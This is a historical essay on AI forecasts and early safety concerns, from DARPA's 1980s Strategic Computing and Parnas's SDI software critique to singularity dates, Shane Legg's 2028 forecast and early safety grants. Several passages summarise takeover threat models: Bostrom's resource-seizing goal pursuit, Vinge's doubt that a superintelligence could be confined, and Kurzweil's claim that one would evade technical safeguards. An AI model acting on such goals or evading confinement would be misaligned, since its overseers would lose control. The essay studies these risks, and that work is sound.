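Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules on average and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second, but the vehicle would have to apply 7,000. Writing the rules was also slow. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the early 1970s, took twenty person-years to reach 475 rules, and at that pace the Navy's system would have taken more than 800 person-years.

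DARPA expected the new technology to emerge "during the coming decade", with a series of demonstrations along the way and the effort peaking around 1990. According to Gwern, the targets included autonomous vehicles by the early 1990s and a computer capable of a billion arithmetic operations a second by 1992. These engineering targets were much easier to check than Minsky's "substantially solved".

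The plan also used missile defence as an extreme example of the need for better computers. In March 1983 President Reagan had called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Such a system would have to react so fast that commanders would probably have to place "almost complete reliance" on automation, in circumstances that would be very hard to predict. None of the plan's three projects was a missile defence, but DARPA noted that much of the Navy project's technology would support one.

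### The case against automated decisions

The Pentagon's plans set off a heated debate among the academics who stood to receive the money. Gizmodo describes two groups of critics, one that doubted the AI would ever work and another that feared armies of autonomous robots. Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), thought the plan was dangerous because the AI would not work well enough for the job. Communications of the ACM first published their assessment, and Computers and People reprinted it in 1985.

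The CPSR paper did not object to military projects as such, and it called AI a new and important technology, but it disputed DARPA's reasoning. DARPA argued that faster battles push armies to rely on computers, but that existing computers cannot cope with surprises, so people have to decide. Because people cannot cope with the speed and complexity either, DARPA proposed more powerful computers. The CPSR paper replied that in some situations neither people nor machines can decide reliably, and that a plan promising otherwise gives officials and the public a false sense of security.

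Their evidence came from missile warning systems already in use. A moonrise had triggered one false alarm and a flock of geese another. An operator had loaded a training tape on the wrong drive, and the system treated a simulated attack as real. A failing chip had put random numbers into a message about how many missiles were coming. Borning (1987) describes a false alert at 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at the Strategic Air Command near Omaha showed missiles launched from submarines. In every case, people with common sense had found the mistake in time.

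The CPSR paper argued that expert systems lacked common sense. Someone giving a friend directions to their house does not mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres, because the friend will know what to do about them. Nobody can write all this background knowledge down as rules, because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. An expert system might therefore do well in the situations its designers had imagined and behave bizarrely in others, and DARPA itself had called unpredictability the main problem of modern war.

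The paper also quoted a 1984 exchange in Congress, reported by the Los Angeles Times. Officials had conceded that lasers in space might have to fire at Soviet missiles too quickly for the White House to decide. Senator Joseph Biden began a question by supposing that the president made a mistake. Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, interrupted, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him that Cooper should not be running the programme. One remark in a heated hearing is weak evidence of what DARPA believed, but Cooper's enthusiasm had got Strategic Computing started.

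The CPSR paper overstated its case in one respect. It said the plan clearly intended automatic systems to control strategic weapons, but DARPA had described such control as a likely need of some future missile defence and had not made it one of the programme's projects. The influence of DARPA's forecasts on the warning is still well documented, because the paper quoted them at length as the reason it was written. The underlying worry was older than the forecasts, since a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee had examined the false missile alerts in October 1980, three years before the plan.

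### Parnas on software that nobody can test

David Parnas was harder to dismiss as an opponent of the military. He had spent more than 20 years on software engineering research, including eight on software for military aircraft, and he sat on the SDI office's advisory panel on computing for battle management. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays with his letter. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins with the question of why software fails more often than bridges or engines.

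In most traditional engineering products, a small change in input causes a small change in output, so an engineer who tests a beam at several loads can trust it at the loads in between. Software lacks this property because a single different digit can send a program down a different path, and a large program has too many possible states for anyone to test them all. In practice, programmers make software reliable by releasing it, watching it fail and repairing it. Parnas recalled that the Navy flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and that soldiers in Vietnam worked in computer trucks with debugging notes on the walls.

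Missile defence ruled out each part of this process. No one could test the system under realistic conditions, since that would take a nuclear attack. Its programmers would have to guess how enemy warheads and decoys behaved, and the enemy could change them when it attacked. An attack might destroy part of the computer network, and the battle would be over before anyone could fix a bug. Parnas concluded that even if the software happened to be right, people would "never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded."

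He then considered the proposed remedies. Mathematicians could prove some programs correct, but the proofs he had seen covered programs well under 500 lines long, and a proof shows only that a program matches its specification. Nobody could write a trustworthy specification for missile defence. Better programming methods helped, as he knew from a Navy project begun in 1977 to rebuild an existing program with the best academic techniques. But that project was supposed to take two to four years and was still running in 1985.

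Only one of the eight essays was about AI, and it contradicted DARPA directly. DARPA had praised expert systems because they could explain their reasoning and users could quickly change their rules. Parnas called the rule-based approach "dangerous" because programmers add a rule whenever they find a case the old rules do not cover, and end up with a program whose behaviour nobody understands well. He had read that the program that configured Digital's computers, the usual example of a successful expert system, had become very hard to maintain. Missile defence also had no experts for an expert system to copy, because nobody could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

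*Statement on SDI* (1985), a draft in John McCarthy's computer files, quotes a report in Science that Parnas's resignation had exposed a controversy among computer scientists. Four prominent computer scientists debated the question at MIT that autumn, and Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (1985) warned that reliable software for the system might be impossible. Supporters replied that SDI was a research programme meant to find the better methods that Parnas said did not exist. A less ambitious defence would also have needed less certainty, but Parnas judged the system by Reagan's promise to make nuclear missiles obsolete, which stopping only some of them would not fulfil.

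In his last essay, Parnas wrote that several people had told him they knew the software could not be built but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. He thought the pretence was unjustified and that scientists and engineers should judge worthwhile research on its own merits.

### The warning of 1984 and the collapse

Senior AI researchers had doubts of their own, mostly about their field's future. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Drew McDermott of Yale, who opened the panel, described a worst case for the next five years. DARPA's vehicles would "fail to roll", Japan would give up on the Fifth Generation, every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would fund anything called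 AI. He called this an "AI Winter", a term some people were already using. He did not think it likely, but he wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more pessimistic. He said large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had read a book on the subject, and he expected the companies' presidents to be disappointed and complain to the Secretary of Defense. He admitted that ten years earlier he had promised results within a decade and had not delivered them.

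Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures, but also enough successes to keep the government interested. An audience member recalled that DARPA had sharply cut its speech research in the 1970s after a project that people saw as a failure. Ohlander said the chances of that happening again were "nil". John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, known for his work on R1, thought that disappointed customers would become better informed and keep paying.

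Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at Science magazine, was the only panellist who dwelt on harm to the public. He listed lost jobs, invasions of privacy and programs that might monitor telephone conversations, and he argued that AI researchers should take responsibility for these effects, as physicists did for arms control. The discussion that followed was mainly about funding, training and research.

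The collapse came within those five years. The market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers that ran many AI programs, collapsed in 1987, and Strategic Computing cancelled new spending on AI in 1988, according to *AI winter*, an archived encyclopedia article. In *AI*, a March column for a manufacturing magazine, the MIT roboticist Brooks (1988) wrote that expert systems had entered the "bust side" of their cycle. He found them mildly successful in industry but extremely brittle in situations that didn't fit their rules. He noted that start-ups were already writing business plans for neural networks.

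DARPA got its faster computers, but the expert systems did not improve with them. As programmers added rules, the possible combinations of rules multiplied, and nobody found a practical way to write down everything an expert knows. In 1987 DARPA moved to end its contracts with IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, two companies that were supposed to build general-purpose expert systems. The experimental vehicles were slow, and small changes in the road or scenery confused them. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002, quoted in Gwern) concluded that the programme "never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised". The Fifth Generation's original goals quietly disappeared in the 1990s.

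Drew McDermott's worst-case forecast was still too pessimistic. The US Department of Commerce put the world market for AI systems at about $900 million in 1994. DART, software developed under Strategic Computing, planned logistics for the 1991 Gulf War and reportedly saved the Pentagon more than the whole initiative had cost. The initiative's vehicles were direct predecessors of the driverless cars in DARPA's later races.

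### What became of the sceptics' concerns

The sceptics had made one claim about capability and another about danger, and the outcome supported the claim about capability. Expert systems failed for much the same reason CPSR had given, that rules cannot capture the background knowledge people use when something unexpected happens.

The second claim was never tested. Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a guide to his own critical writings of the time, that the missile defence was never built, so no machine of the kind Parnas described ever had to tell a warhead from a decoy. The CPSR writers had feared that officials would trust AI too much, but the collapse reduced that trust. The failure confirmed the sceptics' technical judgement while removing the most pressing reason to act on their warning. Their objections do not seem to have ended the AI contracts; Roland and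 Shiman attribute the contracts' end to technical failure.

Interest in the question outlasted the boom. *Computing, research, and war* (Beusmans and Wieckert, 1989) discussed the responsibility of researchers funded by the military. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* (Adams, 1990) was an Air Force captain's master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, and Bowyer (2002) turned the software dispute into an ethics lesson for computing students. This attention from critics and teachers did not amount to a funded programme of research on automated decisions. Research on reliable military software could be justified without a forecast about AI, as the Navy project of 1977 shows.

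Parnas also made a forecast in 1985, writing that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted and that he did not expect the next 20 years of research to change that. Nobody proved him wrong in those 20 years, but this is weak support for his forecast because nobody built the full system he had in mind. His argument also depended less on the state of AI than CPSR's did. A machine with common sense would resolve much of CPSR's objection, but its owners still could not rehearse a nuclear attack before relying on it.

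## Singularity dates and the first safety donations, 1988 to 2015

After expert systems failed, few AI researchers would say when machines might match people. The dates came instead from a few people at the edge of the field who tracked the falling price of computing power. Muehlhauser counts 18 forecasts of human-level AI from a close-knit group of futurists who talked on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat in the 1990s, compared with three published between 1971 and 1992. The count may exaggerate the group's dominance, because the people who collected the forecasts worked with an institute that one of these futurists had co-founded. That institute was one of the first organisations to raise money for AI safety.

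### Dates from the price of computing

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University estimated how much computing a machine would need to do the work of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and scaled the figure up to the whole brain. He arrived at about ten trillion calculations a second. Extending the trend in computing prices, he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

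If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every $d$ years, an affordable machine will match the brain's speed in $d\log_2(B/C)$ years, where $B$ is the speed of the brain and $C$ is the speed of a machine that one can afford today. The logarithm makes the predicted date insensitive to errors in $B$. Underestimating $B$ by a factor of 1,000 makes the date too early by about ten doublings, or 15 years if each doubling takes 18 months.

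But the formula predicts only when the hardware will be available. In a separate 2016 study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser gave the method very little weight, partly because most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. Computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and built a home with others. By one estimate based on Moravec's approach, anyone could rent a human brain's worth of computing in 2015 for about $3 an hour, but nobody had built human-level AI.

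Moravec expected intelligent robots to displace people and did not much mind, since he saw them as humanity's descendants. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, was more worried. In 1983 he popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when machines smarter than people make the future impossible to foresee. In a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He took his account of how this would happen from Good. He listed human extinction among the possible results and doubted that anyone could keep such a machine confined. He did not expect a ban to hold either, because any country or company that broke it would gain too much. He preferred using computers to make people more intelligent.

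The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached the largest audience. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, conversing so well that judges would take it for a person. In 2005 he predicted the singularity for 2045. He wrote at length about engineered diseases and runaway nanotechnology, but on balance he expected humanity to survive. He thought a superior intelligence would get around any purely technical safeguard, so the best protection was to develop AI in an open society whose values it would absorb.

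| Forecaster and year | What was to arrive | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | A brain's computing power for $1,000 | By 2030 | The hardware ran ahead of the intelligence |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A machine that passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Not yet due |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | AI that improves itself beyond human level | About 2020 | Missed |
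| Yudkowsky, 2001 | The same, built by his own institute | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Missed |
| Legg, 2011 | Roughly human-level AI | Centred on 2028 | Not yet due |

The futurists' forecasts in the table have held up better than Simon's and Minsky's, but largely because the futurists chose distant dates. Surveys of AI experts in the 2010s gave similar dates, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Muehlhauser suspects that Moravec's and Kurzweil's well-known extrapolations had strongly influenced many of the experts.

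### Joy's alarm and Yudkowsky's haste

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and received an advance copy of his book. Joy had assumed that chips would stop improving at the usual rate around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that the trend could continue until 2030, when computers might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in Wired magazine in April 2000, he combined Kurzweil's dates with Moravec's claim that biological species rarely survive a meeting with superior competitors. He also warned of dangers from genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and concluded that people should give up some kinds of research.

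Joy's essay is unusually good evidence of a forecast's influence, because he described how it changed his own thinking. He had known of the idea of intelligent robots for years, but the new date made him think he might live to see them. He responded by asking scientists to stop, which left donors with no specific work to fund.

In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on the futurists' mailing lists, expected self-improving AI around 2020 and a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He initially concluded from these dates that the safest course was to build the AI sooner. He also assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, originally to build such a machine. In 2001 he guessed that the institute's AI would surpass people in about 2008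 or 2010.

Yudkowsky soon decided that the assumption about morality was a mistake. He now thought an extremely capable AI could still pursue a worthless or lethal goal, so someone would have to work out how to give it good aims before building it, a problem he called Friendly AI. He later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and in 2008 he published a series of blog posts about his errors. He thereby disowned his early dates as well as his early optimism. The warning that made him known came afterwards, so it did not depend on them.

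In its *December 2012 Newsletter*, the Singularity Institute advised supporters to take any predicted date for human-level AI "with a large grain of salt" and to plan for the possibility that it was near as well as far off. The advice came in response to a paper by Armstrong and Sotala, which found that experts' forecasts looked much like everyone else's.

That finding rested on a mistake in the data, according to a note now on the Singularity Institute's own copy of the newsletter. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* gives the corrected figures: 54 percent of predictions by people working on AGI were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 percent for futurists and 27 percent for other AI researchers. People who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to work on it, so the gap need not mean that they knew more. The institute's advice about uncertainty remains reasonably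 sound despite the correction.

### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the renamed professional association where McDermott had warned of an AI winter, took up the subject in 2008. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired a panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's page on the panel lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Dietterich and Barbara Grosz. David Waltz, one of the few forecasters of the 1980s, led the group on ethics and law. The page cites Good and Vinge as reasons to examine the question of control.

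Most of the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. The chairs liked the historical connection but saw little resemblance between the two situations. The biologists had suddenly gained a new power to alter genes. AI researchers openly called their own field's progress somewhat disappointing, according to *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009).

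The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". These included protecting privacy, getting machines to explain their reasoning, moving control smoothly between machines and people, and assigning legal liability when an autonomous system causes unforeseen damage. The panel also wanted research on malicious software that could learn about its victims, before criminals built it.

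Horvitz and Selman's interim report gives the panel's conclusion about an intelligence explosion but not the reasoning behind it. AAAI had asked the panel to consider the timing of possible successes, but the report contains no dates, so readers can't tell how unlikely the members thought the radical outcomes were, or over what period. The report does recommend research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, which are both things that someone worried about loss of control could also have asked for.

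A commentary printed with the report in 2012, under the title *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, took the singularity more seriously, but its tone was just as calm. It recommended improving how people and computers work together, and predicted that more and more people would join the effort anyway, "mostly for happy reasons".

### Shane Legg's 2028

Shane Legg, a New Zealand computer scientist, wrote a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, which won him a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch. He then co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that his forecast went back to reading Kurzweil around 2001.

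Legg took two trends from the book, the growth of computing power and of data. He reasoned that if both continued, anyone who found an algorithm to exploit them would profit enormously, so people would look for one and probably find it. During the 2020s they could then train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected big things to follow. By October 2023, when the interview came out, he thought that stage had arrived. His argument is better than Moravec's because it also explains why the software would appear.

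At the end of 2011 Legg described his forecast for human-level AI as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates, with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. If the curve starts from the day he wrote, those figures imply a median of about 2027 and an 80 percent chance of arrival between 2021 and 2036. In an interview earlier that year he had given a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. The two forecasts have similar medians, but the interview forecast covers a much wider range of dates, so the absence of human-level AI in 2040 would be strong evidence against the log-normal forecast and very weak evidence against the interview one.

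He also made a shorter-term forecast of an "impressive proto-AGI" by the end of 2019, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, more than two years late. This single network could caption images, chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it could not process sound.

Legg gave warnings along with his forecast dates. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk he gave to 50 people at Birkbeck College in London on Halloween 2009. On his last slide, Legg described a scenario for the early 2020s in which researchers would understand how to build learning networks and how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would work on brain-like designs, and the promising ones would get time on the largest supercomputers, which would be a thousand times faster than a good desktop machine.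 An almost human-level program might become superintelligent when it moved from a desktop to a supercomputer. Legg added that by then there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI".

In 2011 he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance that humans would go extinct within about a year of human-level AI at maybe 5 percent, maybe 50, and said nobody had a good estimate. He wanted much more money for the problem but thought the main obstacle was cultural. He said serious study of the danger would stay on the fringe until people expected human-level AI within their lifetimes. He also feared that companies and governments might then panic in secret and start an arms race.

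In a 2009 blog post, which the forum post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes, Legg objected that the Singularity Institute was betting on one "highly constrained" horse. Rather than have everyone wait for a theory of safety, he proposed a parent organisation that would back several AGI teams, drop the ones that stalled and develop general ideas about safety in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design safe.

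DeepMind followed the same order of work, though it was not quite that organisation. Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference. Thiel was a major donor to the institute, whose circle worried about AGI, and he became one of the first backers of DeepMind, which set out to build it. Legg told Patel that DeepMind probably sped up AI capabilities somewhat, though he thought much of the progress would have come before long without it.

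Safety staff were hard to find. DeepMind's first safety researcher, hired around 2013, had already published on the subject but would agree to work on it only part-time, because he feared that giving up capability research would hurt his career. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for a reported £400 million, the founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale and barred military use of their technology. Google did not disclose who sat on the board, so it is hard to say what the condition achieved. Still, the founders asked for the board when they had the most bargaining power, and they would have had little reason to do so if they had thought AGI was a century away.

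Legg has kept to his date, and in 2023 he joked that someone would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, even though he had only ever claimed a 50 percent chance. The Decoder reports that late in 2025 he repeated those odds for "minimal AGI" and expected full AGI, which could do things like devise new scientific theories, to follow three to six years later. He also proposed a test in which a system must pass a broad set of ordinary cognitive tasks, after which teams of people with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point. On 25 November 2026 he gave a provisional estimate of 65 percent for minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

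Legg has held his forecast for about 25 years and has become more confident as the date approaches. It has neither failed nor succeeded yet. The 2011 target of "roughly human level" was looser than "minimal AGI", so there is some room to argue about what would count as success.

His colleagues have moved toward his view. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the company set up a body in September 2026 to discuss what follows AGI, because it believes AGI is close. Researchers in the wider field were more doubtful when AAAI last surveyed them. In its March 2025 report, cited in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, 76 percent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up the methods of the day was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The survey predates the advances of 2026, and the question was about one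 route to AGI rather than when AGI would arrive.

### Bostrom, Musk and ten million dollars

Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, was among the first wealthy people to take up the cause of AI safety. At a physics conference in Copenhagen in August 2011, he said he had no doubt that people would create superior AI in the near future, and that he feared it would wipe them out. A sympathetic physicist in the audience wrote in a blog post, *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (Backreaction, 2011), that she wished she had something intelligent to tell him. Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) near Boston in 2014.

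*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave these donors an argument to cite. Bostrom reasoned that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable machine could have almost any final goal. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without people who might interfere. A machine told to make paperclips, or to settle a mathematical conjecture, might therefore take apart everything within reach to do it. As with Wiener's bottle factory, the danger is that the machine carries out a flawed goal to the letter. If AI went quickly from human level to far beyond it, nobody would have time to correct the mistake.

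Very little of Bostrom's case for starting safety work depends on when human-level AI arrives. He reported expert surveys in which the most-cited AI scientists gave a median date of 2050, but he thought the surveys put too little weight on later arrival. A reader could accept his case while expecting human-level AI late in the century.

Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book in August 2014 and suggested that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In November he wrote in a comment on Edge.org that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, in which he had invested, had no idea how fast progress was. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. The comment soon disappeared from the site.

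Both deadlines have passed, the later one in 2024, without the sort of catastrophe that Musk's other remarks in 2014 suggested. As a forecast of disaster, his statement failed, and it was the first of several in which he missed the date. It can also be read as a statement about risk, but that reading is too vague to score, because "something seriously dangerous" has no agreed meaning and a risk can be real without producing an accident.

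In January 2015, two months after his forecast, Musk gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He said in FLI's announcement that leading AI researchers had called safety important and that he agreed with them. He meant an open letter that FLI had just released, which called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter described steady progress and gave no date for human-level AI. Musk's sense of urgency may well have decided the size or speed of the gift, but he did not give his forecast as a reason for it.

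The signatories included Legg and Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and three members of the AAAI panel, Horvitz, Selman and Dietterich. An accompanying document on research priorities quoted both the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its call for more research. The letter was broad enough for someone who cared only about self-driving cars to sign it. In its first overview of the field, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the charity evaluator GiveWell was unsure how many signatories thought that loss of control needed work.

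FLI asked for proposals on proving that software meets its specification, keeping systems secure, and letting people control an AI once it is running. It also invited work on law, jobs and public education. GiveWell reports that FLI received more than 300 applications, seeking nearly $100 million in total. In July 2015 FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, part of it from Open Philanthropy, which was just entering the field. Several teams planned to study how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. Others planned work on AI that explains its decisions, the economic effects of automation, human control of weapons, and the goals of superintelligent systems. The largest project was a policy research centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge.

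Before Musk's gift, AI safety research had very little funding. The Singularity Institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took in $1,237,557 in 2014, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had an annual budget of about $1 million in 2013. Musk's $10 million would have paid for both institutes for more than four years. The large number of grant applications suggests that a lack of money had been one thing holding researchers back, although some applicants surely became interested in safety only because grants were available.

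By its own account, GiveWell first took an interest because the stakes were high and philanthropists were paying little attention. It recommended Bostrom's book as the most detailed argument for one particular danger, without endorsing all of it, and found the published objections largely unconvincing. It guessed that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. It still argued for acting early because research fields take years to build and its guess could be wrong.

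In March 2015 Andrew Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't worry about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that killer robots might exist in the far future, but that nobody could do anything useful about them yet, and that talk of them distracted people from the jobs that machines would soon take. Simon had made a similar complaint about misplaced worry in 1966, but he saw unemployment as the distraction.

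Ng's comparison is a capability forecast as confident as Musk's, but it escaped scrutiny more easily because it gave no year. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had signed the letter, replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived. His reply is apt because the companies involved were spending heavily to develop the technology that Ng called remote.

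His claim that nothing useful could be done yet was easier to test, and research soon contradicted it. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without having to define one. Instead, people repeatedly chose the better of two short clips of its attempts. The researchers presented the technique as a way to give machines goals that people cannot easily specify, and within five years OpenAI was using a later version to train ChatGPT.

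## Open Philanthropy's ten percent forecast and its grants

In 2015 GiveWell guessed that the largest risks from AI were at least a couple of decades away. A year later Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, by 2036. Open Philanthropy had grown out of a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), he called the 10 percent figure moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1 percent or more.

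Several kinds of AI would have counted under Karnofsky's 10 percent forecast. One could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology as important as the steam engine. Another could do the jobs that earn more than half of the world's wages, for about what people cost to hire. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons would also have counted if they changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. None of these would have to match people at everything, so the forecast included more possibilities than a forecast of human-level AI.

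### Three friends and a list of problems

Karnofsky started with surveys and trends, the evidence he thought readers would expect, but gave it little weight. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, considered the most useful survey to be the one of highly cited AI scientists that Bostrom had also used. The scientists' median answer for when machines would have a 10 percent chance of doing most human jobs was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky suspected that they had answered without much thought. Enthusiasts might give dates that were too early, while people who extrapolated from the field's past might miss how much money and talent had recently come in. He learned even less from the trend in computing power, since affordable computers might already have matched the brain's processing power.

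Karnofsky relied mostly on long conversations with three friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all early in their research careers. They had spent months listing "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. Three more young researchers later joined them. They discussed what research might solve each problem. The list did not seem especially long. It looked as if many of the problems might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky summed up the group's opinions as a 10 percent chance or more.

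Recent results made this plausible. The best program's error rate in the main image-recognition contest had fallen from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, below a trained person's 5.1 percent. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had also improved speech recognition, and a program that used it had beaten a top professional at Go. Karnofsky thought one to three more advances as broad as deep learning might be enough. For comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells no more than a 5 percent chance of competing with ordinary meat in 20 years, because he could identify which steps would be slow.

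This is a weak basis for a forecast that would guide a large foundation. The advisers were friends, the list was private, and outsiders could not check the conversations. Karnofsky acknowledged all this and did not expect to convince outsiders. But he also named findings that would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of problems. The group was also studying the technology that later drove the field. Amodei later became a prominent forecaster himself.

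### What the number decided

Karnofsky wrote that AI would probably have been a focus area even without this forecast, but that the forecast was "important to prioritize the cause as highly as we're planning to". In a companion post the same month, he explained that a danger 20 years away is already urgent for a foundation, because philanthropy tends to produce results slowly, by helping fields and institutions grow.

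The forecast also weakened an objection that had held him back. He used to think that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that present safety research would be useless. That is much less likely if transformative AI arrives within 20 years. He also changed his mind because researchers had shown him technical problems worth working on regardless of when it arrived. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, also from 2016, he described his change of view on AI risk as fairly dramatic.

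Open Philanthropy publicly cited a capability forecast as a reason for its priorities when it set them. The evidence for the earlier cases is less direct. But Karnofsky was explaining why AI ranked so high among causes, not why any particular group got a grant. The ranking first redirected senior staff's time, which he considered scarcer than money.

Karnofsky put the most weight on misuse, such as a dictator with a decisive new technology, and on accidents, in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal and people cannot easily stop it. He thought a catastrophic accident unlikely overall but serious enough to matter. He ranked job losses lower because they would probably come gradually, do less extreme harm and attract other funders.

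### The objection from false alarms

Karnofsky often heard that AI researchers had raised false alarms before and that he should heavily discount what they said now. He answered with Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), which Open Philanthropy had wanted partly for this purpose. He accepted that researchers had overestimated progress in at least one period, before the mid-1970s, and that there was a substantial chance Open Philanthropy would have believed them. But he argued that they had been fairly cautious since then. He would discount their claims somewhat because people tend to be enthusiastic about their own field, but he thought the history gave him little reason to discount them further. He cited the study again in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), where he disclosed that several of the reports he was using came from his own organisation.

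The claim about circumspection is weaker than it sounds. Muehlhauser found hardly any forecasts of human-level AI from the 1970s and 1980s, so there were few that could have turned out to be false alarms. Many later forecasts had target dates after 2016, so nobody could yet call them false. He also warned that his sample of forecasts might be heavily biased. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), he concluded that he could learn little from past long-range forecasts, partly because so many were too vague to score. This lack of evidence weakens both Karnofsky's reassurance and the critics' story of repeated false alarms.

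Karnofsky's count also leaves out the 1980s because, he says, the excitement then was about expert systems and not human-level AI. That reason is a little too convenient, since his own definition of transformative AI did not require general intelligence, and Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised intelligent computers within ten years. But hardly anyone expected expert systems to match the industrial revolution, so the decade is perhaps only a partial false alarm.

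How much should decades of disappointment lower the odds? A version of Laplace's rule of succession, a standard method for events that have never happened, gives a rough answer. Suppose that in 1956 AI had a 1 in $k$ chance of arriving in its first year, and that each year of failure makes the next year's success slightly less likely. After $n$ years without success, the chance of arrival in the next $m$ years is

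$$\frac{m}{k+n+m-1}.$$

With $k = 100$, the chance of arrival within 20 years was about 17 percent in 1956 and 11 percent in 2016. With $k = 300$, it fell from about 6 percent to 5 percent. Sixty years of failure therefore reduced the chance by at most about a third, and the arbitrary choice of $k$ made a larger difference. On this test, Karnofsky was right that the discount should be modest.

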